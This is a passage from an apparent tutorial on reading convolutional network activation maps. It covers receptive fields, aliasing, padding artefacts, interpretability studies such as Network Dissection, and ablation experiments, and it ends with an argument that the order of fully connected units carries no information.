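Suppose a conv5 map has a bright cell at row 2 and column 9. The centre of its window is at pixel row 17 + 16 × 2 = 49 and pixel column 17 + 16 × 9 = 161. The window extends 81 pixels from its centre in every direction, so it covers rows −32 to 130 and columns 80 to 242. Only rows 0 to 130 and columns 80 to 226 are inside the photograph. The bright cell means that the channel's pattern is present somewhere in that region. The pattern need not fill the region or fit inside the small square that the cell covers when a program stretches the map over the photograph.

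The pattern can also be off-centre in the window. For example, if a conv5 filter had large weights only in its left-hand column, its channel would activate one cell to the right of the pattern. The offset would be the same everywhere, so the layout would still be correct, but the whole map would be shifted about 16 pixels to the right.

Neighbouring conv5 windows are 163 pixels wide and only 16 pixels apart, so they share 147 columns of pixels. This overlap is one reason conv5 maps tend to show blobs several cells wide instead of isolated dots, so the size of a blob does not reliably indicate the size of an object.

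The usual overlay adds a small error. Stretching 13 cells over 227 pixels places the middle of the first cell near pixel 8, but the centre of its window is at pixel 17. The overlay is accurate at the centre of the photograph but places the outermost cells about nine pixels too close to the edges. A program can avoid this by drawing the value of cell *i* at pixel 17 + 16*i*, counting from *i* = 0.

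In networks with several paths between input and output, the windows from different paths can also have different centres. Araujo and colleagues construct a small network where this happens, with padding on only one of its two paths. One unit in it depends on six input values, while its neighbour depends on five. The example network has a single path, so it avoids this problem.

### Pixels near the centre count most

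Receptive fields grew quickly after AlexNet. Among ImageNet convolutional networks, Araujo and colleagues give sizes of 212 pixels for VGG-16 after its last pooling layer, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. If the receptive field of every unit in the last layer covers the entire image, the argument from locality no longer strictly holds, and it is not clear why positions in the map should correspond to positions in the image.

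Some pixels in the window influence the unit more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measure a pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel. They define the effective receptive field as the region where this influence is not negligible. The toolbox's backward pane shows the same derivative for a single photograph when users choose backpropagation.

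Counting paths explains the result. In a stack of three layers, each with a filter three positions wide and all weights equal to one, a pixel can affect a unit by several routes. The nominal receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the number of routes from each pixel is

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

The central pixel has seven of the 27 routes, and each pixel at the edge has one. As layers accumulate, these counts approach a Gaussian, or bell curve, for the same reason that the sum of many dice does. For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$ and stride 1, its standard deviation is

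$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The width of the bell curve thus grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the nominal receptive field grows with $n$, so the effective part takes up a shrinking share of the window. With 20 layers of width 3, the nominal field is 41 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is about 3.7. About 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels.

The proof assumes that every layer has the same weights and that there is no ReLU, and neither is true of a trained network. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the prediction. In artificial networks with up to tens of layers, the effective width grew as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$, and its share of the nominal width shrank as $n^{-0.43}$. They also trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes. Its top units had a nominal field 505 pixels across. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training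 and 150 afterwards, which is still less than a tenth of the nominal area.

By the same reasoning, if all the example network's weights were equal and its pooling layers took averages, about 95% of the influence on a conv5 unit along each axis would come from the central 106 of its 163 pixels. Real weights are not equal, and ReLU makes the influence depend on the photograph, so this rough figure is a poor guide to any particular cell. The backward pane is a better guide for one cell and one photograph.

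Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" to mean the whole region of the image that can affect a unit, which most other authors call the receptive field.

### Small shifts and aliasing

The stride-2 example above shows how a shift of one place can make a detected edge disappear. In signal processing, this is called aliasing. When a program keeps only some values of a signal that changes quickly, those values can misrepresent the signal. Wheels in films seem to turn backwards for the same reason. The standard protection is to blur the signal before discarding values, so that each remaining value is partly based on its neighbours.

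Zhang points out that a pooling layer with stride 2 works in two steps. It takes the maximum at every position, then discards every other result. Only the first step is equivariant. For the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and windows two places wide, the layer outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one place, it outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. To reduce this difference, Zhang adds a small blur between the two steps. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer but still not equal.

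Zhang measured how far the internal maps of a VGG network departed from equivariance for every possible shift of 32 × 32 images. The images wrapped around at the edges so that the edges could not affect the result. The maps were perfectly equivariant up to the first pooling layer. After that layer, they were equivariant only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled the required multiple.

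AlexNet is more sensitive to shifts than the later networks in Zhang's comparison. When he gave it two shifted crops of the same ImageNet photograph, its top class was the same for both 78.2% of the time, against 89.2% for ResNet-50. Blurring raised AlexNet's figure to 82.5% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. He did not blur AlexNet's first layer fully, because running its filters at stride 1 would take too much computation. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a compromise for an AlexNet used to compare images, which reduces the stride of conv1 from 4 to 2 and adds a blur with a stride of 2. The total stride is still 4, so the cells of the map still correspond to the same positions in the image.

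Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested several widely used networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, shifting each photograph by one pixel. With ordinary crops, one version of ResNet-50 changed its top class for 6% of the photographs and another version for 14%. With small copies of the photographs on a black background, the figures were 20% and 29%. The second test is harsher partly because the networks were not trained on such images.

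Their comparison of layers is more relevant to activation maps than these totals. They moved an object vertically and plotted maps from three networks. In VGG16, the bright area followed the object even in the last layer, though not exactly. In the last layers of ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, a map could light up for one position of the object and be blank for another. They also trained classifiers on the output of successive layers. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time for early layers, and increasingly often for deeper layers.

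Azulay and Weiss put the cumulative stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so they estimate that exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts. Araujo and colleagues give the stride as 32, which would make it one in 1,024. With either stride, nearly all shifts have no guarantee of exact invariance.

Aliasing affects a map more when its channel responds only to a precise position. If a channel is active only when an eye is exactly in the middle of the window, a stride of 2 will miss half of the positions along each axis. If the channel also responds, more weakly, when the eye is a few pixels off, some unit will always respond. As the eye moves, the activation will spread over the neighbouring cells in different proportions, but its total will stay roughly the same. A viewer can therefore trust a broad blob more than a single bright cell, and can check a doubtful cell by moving the photograph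 a few pixels and drawing the map again. Users of the toolbox make this check whenever they move in front of the webcam. Yosinski and colleagues found many conv5 channels that kept tracking faces, shoulders and text as people moved, so aliasing does not make maps at that depth unreadable.

Azulay and Weiss show with a small calculation why blurring is only a partial remedy. They take a single 1 in a row of zeros, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every other value. Depending on where the 1 was, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But if the next layer's ReLU has a bias of −5, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a positive value. In their tests, a one-pixel shift could still change a blurred network's answer about 15% of the time for the small copies. A network without any stride avoids this problem.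 One they trained on 32 × 32 images was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as a similar network with strides, but the extra computation is prohibitive for large photographs.

The method in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanic, 2020) keeps the stride, but at each downsampling step it compares the possible grids and keeps the one with the most energy. In the step example, the even positions of the stride-1 output are all zero and the odd positions contain the 1, so the method would keep the odd ones. The edge would then show up after any shift. Because the choice of grid depends on the image, a cell in the map no longer has a fixed place in the photograph. Cell 0 stands for position 0 with one image and position 1 with another, so the program has to record which grid it chose. Chaman and Dokmanic tested consistency on images that wrap around at the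 edges, which real photographs do not.

Stride remains the accepted explanation for the loss of shift equivariance in recent work. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed set of positions regardless of the input must break equivariance. In its example, pooling the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, ... in pairs gives 1, 3, 5 before a shift of one place and 2, 4, 6 after it, so the two outputs share no values. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still lists blurring and selecting grids by energy as the remedies to build on. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives bounds on how much aliasing a strided layer with one-dimensional filters can produce. Transformers have a similar problem, because a small shift moves pixels from one image patch into the next.

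### Padding and the borders of the map

The proof of equivariance also fails near the edges of the image, because the filter processes padding zeros the same way as real values.

For example, the earlier hand-made filter, with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), outputs zero everywhere on an image of ones without padding. With one ring of zeros around the image, the left-hand column of the output is 3, with 2 in the two corners, because the step from the padding to the image looks like an edge from dark to light. This produces a bright line in the map that matches nothing in the image. The next layer can combine this line with its own padding and pass the disturbance further inwards. A network can also use the false edge, because a unit that responds to it in effect detects the left border and gives later layers information about absolute position that pure convolution would not provide.

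Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, came across such artefacts in a traffic light detector. The detector found a small but clearly visible light with high confidence in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next, although the scene had moved only slightly up or down. The detector uses a 512-channel layer for small objects. When the researchers averaged this layer's maps over all the test images, the averages contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

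An average map also reflects where things tend to appear in the photographs. One channel was most active in the upper half of the image and another around the street, probably because their patterns occur there. To separate the two influences, Alsallakh and colleagues fed the network an input of zeros. The first layer's maps were uniform, as expected. In the second layer, a border one cell wide differed from the rest, and in later layers the border grew thicker and broke up into several lines. From the eighth layer on, these lines spread inwards.

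The lines affected detection. A traffic light in the affected band had a detection score of 7%, but the score became high again when the researchers shifted the image up or down. Retraining was a possible complication, but a comparison with mirror padding, which fills the border with copies of nearby values instead of zeros, made the cause clear. With mirror padding, the detector found lights in the former blind spots, and the average maps became largely uniform.

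A layer can also use its padding unevenly. If the last step of a strided filter stops short of the far edge, the layer uses the zeros on the left and top but not those on the right and bottom. It uses both sides equally only if the size rule given earlier produces a whole number without rounding.

The common input width of 224 pixels breaks this rule at all five downsampling layers of ResNet and MobileNet. Alsallakh and colleagues found that some of the filters near those layers had become asymmetric on average. When they retrained five networks with a width of 225, adding a one-pixel-wide strip that contained no information, the filters became more symmetric and top-1 accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

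Caffe's 227-pixel input meets the condition at every downsampling layer of the example network. The windows in each map are therefore placed symmetrically across the image, with the conv5 centres running from pixel 17 to pixel 209. Conv1 has no padding, so false edges can first occur in conv2. By conv5 the padding can affect the four outermost cells on each side. Only the middle 5 × 5 cells, 25 of the 169, have windows wholly inside the photograph.

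Pixels near the edge also affect the result less. A corner pixel of the photograph belongs to only one conv1 window, while an interior pixel belongs to four, six or nine, depending on its position relative to the stride of 4. Alsallakh and colleagues count the paths from each pixel through whole networks and find the same two effects, a weaker border and a checkerboard pattern inside it. The checkerboard appears in VGG-19 when they widen its pooling windows from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 at a stride of 2. Every pooling layer in the example network also uses 3 × 3 windows at a stride of 2.

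## What the maps show about learned features, and how such readings are tested

A bright cell in a conv5 map marks a region of the photograph where the channel's pattern occurs, but the map does not identify the pattern. To identify it, people compare the channel's maps for many images and look for what the bright regions have in common. Yosinski and colleagues did this with the toolbox, and their main example is channel 151 of conv5. Its map lights up on human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces. ImageNet has no class for faces, though many of its photographs contain them, so the network learned to detect them without a label. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that detecting a face gives the network partial evidence for a later decision. A human face might make "bow tie" a more likely answer than "tabby".

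Conv4 and conv5 also have channels that respond to text, flowers and fruit. Channel 111 of conv5 seems more specialised than channel 151. It responds strongly to a cat's face, its nine top images all show cats, and its synthesized images contain catlike fur and ears. Channel 151 also responds to cats and lions, but its nine top images all show human faces, so someone who looked only at those images would mistake it for a detector of human faces.

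### Testing a guess with a webcam

Suppose a viewer thinks that channel 151 detects faces. If that is right, the bright cells should follow a face across the frame, stay bright when the person turns their head or dims the lamp, and go dark when a hand covers the face. If the channel instead detects skin colour, the map will stay bright because the hand is also skin-coloured. These explanations are hard to tell apart in photographs, where faces nearly always appear with skin, hair and shoulders. A person in front of a webcam can test them separately in a few seconds by covering one feature at a time.

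Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 kept responding to faces through changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. But when the camera showed a person and no object from the 1,000 classes, the network's output probabilities kept changing, often because of camera noise alone. Layers fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive.

One counterexample disproves a guess about a channel, but successful trials cannot show that nothing else activates it, because the user tries only the objects within reach. The user also chooses which channels to test and judges by eye whether a map fits. A claim about a whole layer needs a count of its channels and a fixed rule for deciding whether a map matches.

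### Local and distributed codes

Activation maps are easiest to interpret when the network uses a local code, in which each concept has its own channel. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern of activity across many channels, and each channel takes part in many concepts. For example, two channels might have activations of 4 and 2 wherever there is a dog, and 2 and 4 wherever there is a flower. A later layer can tell dogs from flowers by subtracting one activation from the other, but a person looking at only one of the maps sees bright patches on both dogs and flowers.

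Yosinski and colleagues found more local codes than they expected. They describe the later convolutional layers as "somewhat local", with channels for natural parts such as wheels and faces. Other channels match no natural part, which they say could mean that the network divides up the visual world differently from people. The examples in their main figure were hand-picked for variety and clarity, so they don't show how common such channels are. The paper also suggests that, when a new model is trained on top of conv4 or conv5, it could help to favour solutions in which most of the new weights are zero, if each new feature needs only a few of the existing channels.

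### Channels that respond to several things

In the earlier example, the nine top images for channel 2 of conv5 all showed dogs, but its map also lit up on a flowered blanket. If dogs excite a channel a little more than flowers do, it could respond to thousands of flower photographs in the training set without any of them reaching the top nine. The deconvolved top images miss the flowers too, because they start from the same nine photographs, while the synthesized images partly hinted at them. A map includes moderate responses, but only to what is in the photograph, so channel 2 might also respond to a third thing that nobody has tested yet.

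This channel may respond to both dogs and flowers because they share a visual pattern. A dark nose in pale fur looks a little like the dark centre of a pale flower, and a channel that detected this arrangement would have a single meaning, though English has no word for it. The channel may also respond to two unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, and that this is one of the main reasons to study directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of channels, such as the difference between the two channels in the dog and flower example.

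A proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels. The made-up example below has two channels and three features. The last three columns are for units in the next layer that detect dogs, flowers and wheels, respectively.

| Present at the position | Channel A | Channel B | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | ReLU(A + B − 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
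| dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog and flower | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Channel A's map would be bright on both dogs and wheels, though they look nothing alike. The next layer can still separate all three features because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. But if a dog and a flower occur at the same position, as in the last row, the next layer wrongly detects a wheel, so the arrangement works only when the features rarely coincide.

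*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists interpretable neurons among the observations that a theory of features has to explain. It notes that reports of such neurons met with some scepticism, and that several researchers responded with extremely detailed studies of a few neurons. The paper works from the view that networks represent features as directions. On this view, a channel with one clear meaning is a special case in which a feature's direction happens to line up with a single channel. Sparse autoencoders are a newer, automatic way to search for the other directions.

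### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, surveyed whole layers instead of selected channels. They compared two networks with the same AlexNet design, one trained on ImageNet classification and the other trained to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Scene labels do not name objects, so a lamp detector in the scene network cannot be a copy of a label. Scenes also have obvious parts, the objects in them, whereas the useful parts of an object are less clear.

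For each channel, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images with the highest activations and kept only the regions that activated it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then named what the regions had in common, crossed out the images that did not fit and chose one of six levels of description, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each set included three decoys, which workers had to reject before they could submit. In each layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. The themes in early layers were mostly simple elements and colours, and objects and scenes became more common in later layers.

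Of the 256 channels in the scene network's pool5, 115 did not detect objects. The others included 15 that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that each detected a different type of lamp. In the ImageNet network, 15 pool5 channels detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, which fits the large number of dog breeds among ImageNet's classes. The survey relied on each channel's strongest responses, so it leaves out weaker ones, as the toolbox's top images do. It would probably misclassify a channel like conv5's channel 2 as a dog detector.

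Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network learns some objects and not others. The number of channels for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for identifying a scene. The network therefore seems to learn what helps with its task, as Yosinski and colleagues suggest for faces. In another experiment that supports this, Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs one at a time, always taking the one that mattered least to the network's answer, until the answer became wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the last objects left 87% of the time, and the window 21%.

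Zhou and colleagues located the regions of a photograph that excite a channel and measured their size. They covered part of each photograph with a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, moved the patch in steps of three pixels and recorded how the activation changed, which took about 5,000 runs per photograph. In the ImageNet network, the region that mattered to a pool5 unit was about 70 pixels wide on average, compared with a nominal receptive field of 195. For conv4, the figures were 60 and 131. The toolbox network has layers of the same sizes, so a bright cell in one of its later maps probably also depends on a much smaller area than the nominal receptive field.

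### Network Dissection

Human labelling is slow, and two people may describe the same channel differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work. Their method treats a channel's map as an attempt to outline some concept in the photograph, and measures how well the outline matches one drawn by a person. (These papers use "unit" to mean a whole channel.)

The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". For each channel, the method works as follows:

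1. Run all the images through the network and store the channel's maps.
2. Find the threshold that the channel's activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled outlines by smooth interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the outline of every concept.

In step 3, the program places each value at the centre of its unit's receptive field, which avoids the small error of the usual overlay.

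The comparison in step 5 uses a score called intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels marked for channel $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 300 and the two share 40, the score is 40 / 360 = 0.11. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score. Bau and colleagues then count the different concepts that have at least one detector in a layer and call this the layer's number of unique detectors.

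Two regions of equal size can reach the cut-off of 0.04 when they share just 8% of their area. The cut-off is this low partly because the threshold in step 2 limits the possible scores. If a channel marks 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is inside the outline. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels could never have a detector. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, marking 0.5% at random would give a score of about 0.003, so 0.04 is about 12 times the score expected by chance. Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

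A channel with a low score can still be a useful detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe such a channel in a VGG-16 network trained to recognize scenes. Channel 150 of its last convolutional layer had an IoU of 9% with airplanes, though the training labels included only related scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". They tested it on ImageNet, whose images the network had never seen, with the simple rule that a photograph contains an airplane if the highest value in the channel's map exceeds 23.4. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. (Balanced accuracy gives the photographs with airplanes the same total weight as those without.)

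#### Counts by layer

The researchers also compared the automatic labels with human ones for an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, lists the channels that human raters found interpretable. The counts of these channels depend on the raters' judgements, not on the IoU cut-off.

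| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

About three quarters of the channels in conv5 were interpretable, compared with about half in conv2. Nearly all the interpretable channels in conv1 were for colours or textures, while most of those in conv5 were for objects. The two conv1 channels labelled as objects are doubtful, because a window of 11 × 11 pixels is too small to show most objects. Raters voted on whether those two labels were accurate, and only half the votes were in favour.

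The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable conv5 channels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. For conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns in early layers, and the method cannot recognize a pattern for which Broden has no label. Some disagreements are about how to describe a pattern. For example, the raters said that one conv4 channel detected windows, while the program labeled its pattern "chequered".

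In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran the automatic count on the VGG-16 scene network with slightly different settings, marking the top 1% of activations and comparing them with 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The layer two steps earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. This fits the idea that the network builds objects out of parts, though the counts alone do not show that the later channels use the earlier ones.

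### Random directions and rotated channels

When Network Dissection appeared, there was already evidence against the idea that single channels are special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that the meaning is in a layer's activations as a whole and not in its individual units. They first looked up the held-out images with the highest activations for single units, as many researchers had done before. They then picked random directions $v$ and looked up the images with the highest values of

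$$\langle \phi(x),v\rangle=\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for image $x$. In both cases, the images in a set seemed to belong together. This happened with handwritten digits and with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. If random mixtures look as meaningful as single units, the meaning that people see in a channel may come from the way they look for it.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the channels of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position, the layer's 256 activations form a list of numbers, and a rotation $Q$ replaces it with 256 weighted sums of the same numbers. With two channels and a rotation of 45 degrees, the new channels are

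$$A'=\frac{A-B}{\sqrt2},\qquad B'=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}$$

If A responds only to dogs and B only to flowers, then A′ is positive for dogs and negative for flowers, and B′ responds to both. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If the rest of the network computes $g(f)$ from the original activations $f$, then $g(Q^{\mathsf T}r)$ gives the same output from the rotated activations $r=Qf$.

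The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. If single channels were no better than random directions, the number would have stayed about the same. The larger the rotation, the more detectors were lost. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes and on another trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, but the ImageNet network lost fewer because it had fewer to begin with.

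They also checked that a network can learn from rotated channels. They froze one network's convolutional layers, reset the fully connected layers and retrained them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well whether or not people can interpret its channels.

Rotating the channels also preserves the layout of the maps. Each rotated map is a weighted sum of the original channels, with the same weights at every position, so its upper left cell still corresponds to the upper left of the photograph. Convolution makes the maps line up with the image, but whether a map matches a nameable concept depends on what the network has learned.

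The conflict with Szegedy and colleagues comes partly from their use of top images. To get a high weighted sum, an image has to activate some of the units with large weights, so the top images for any direction are likely to have something in common. IoU also counts the images where the channel responds without the concept being present, and those where the concept is present but the channel does not respond. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated channel whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original channel. The experiments may also concern different layers, because Szegedy and colleagues write about the last feature layer while the rotation was in conv5. The rotation result is the stronger evidence for conv5 because it measures how well channels match concepts instead of relying on how similar the top images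 look. It shows that single channels are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions.

Changes in training can also reduce the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the channels. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, because its input had no colour.

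A channel's meaning can also change when the network learns a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in conv5 kept their concept. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Where the concept changed, the old and new ones often had a similar shape, texture or colour.

Deeper networks tended to have more unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, then DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All five designs date from 2012 to 2016, and the counts depend so much on design and training that they are a poor guide to newer networks.

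### Whether a channel matters to the output

A bright map shows that a pattern is present, but the network might make little use of it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting a channel to zero for every image and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the effect of ablation with class selectivity, a measure of how strongly a channel favours one class. They average each map into a single number and compute

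$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the other classes. The result is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a channel that responds to only one. With averages of 3 and 1, it is 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective channels matter more than others by removing channels and measuring the damage. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. In a small fully connected network for handwritten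 digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing images for them, may be misleading.

This doesn't settle the matter for channels like channel 151 in conv5. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. Faces occur in photographs from many classes, so a face channel could have low class selectivity and still be easy to interpret.

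Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a single channel affects accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, channel 115 of conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the channels in conv5, removing that one channel lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. These losses barely change overall accuracy because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

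Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, since both found a weak link between a channel's selectivity and how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed. Zhou and colleagues also measured the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class, and found that it was larger when the removed channel was more selective.

Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes can exaggerate the damage, because one class may do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions, using a rotation like the one in Network Dissection. Removing a channel generally hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. They also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one that hurt a particular class most. Averaged over all classes, removing five channels this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class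 by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene network. They measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, where guessing would again score 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

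| Channels removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So twenty channels were nearly enough for the network to recognize a ski resort, and without them it did little better than guessing. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important channels left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers chose the channels using training images and measured accuracy on other images, so the selection alone does not explain the result. They also found that channels important to many classes tended to match a concept more closely than channels important to one class or none.

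The same paper also tests networks that generate images. These networks compute their channels before the picture, so switching on part of a channel's map can change what appears in that part of the picture. In a network that generated pictures of churches, switching on 20 door channels at a chosen place could add a door there. This worked where a door would make sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, so the result also depended on the surroundings.

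Ablating one channel at a time can make each channel seem less important than it is. If 15 channels detect buildings, the other 14 may make up for the loss of one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation could explain why studies of class selectivity disagree. Ablation results also depend on the value that replaces a channel's activations. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

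Ablation also tests only the trained network. Even if that network needs a channel that is easy to name, a network trained differently might do the same task without it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in 2020 by penalizing class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that it can make them perform worse. Reducing selectivity also made the networks more robust to realistic kinds of image damage.

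## Why the order of fully connected units carries no information

Network Dissection can compare a conv5 channel with outlines in a photograph because the channel's activations have rows and columns. The 4,096 activations of fc6 form a plain list. Yosinski and colleagues write that the order of the units in a fully connected network is irrelevant, so plots of their activations "are not spatially informative". If a program arranged the fc6 list as a 64 × 64 picture, the result would look much like an enlarged activation map, but the positions in it would have no spatial meaning.

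Mathematically, the units in a fully connected layer can be reordered, together with their weights, without changing the network's output. A unit's place in the list is therefore arbitrary, and so is the place of its dot in a plot. The activations themselves are still informative, since the network classifies every photograph using only the 4,096 numbers in fc6.

### Reordering the units

Take two fully connected layers in a row. The first has weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, and the second has weights $W_2$. Leaving out the second layer's biases, which play no part in the argument, the output is

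$$y=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)$$

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by $P$ puts its entries in a new order, and multiplying by the transpose $P^{\mathsf T}$ puts them back, so $P^{\mathsf T}P$ is the identity. Reordering the hidden units means replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\mathsf T}$. The output stays the same:

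$$\begin{aligned}(W_2P^{\mathsf T})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PW_1x+Pb_1)&=W_2P^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(P(W_1x+b_1)\big)\\&=W_2P^{\mathsf T}P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)\\&=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)\end{aligned}$$

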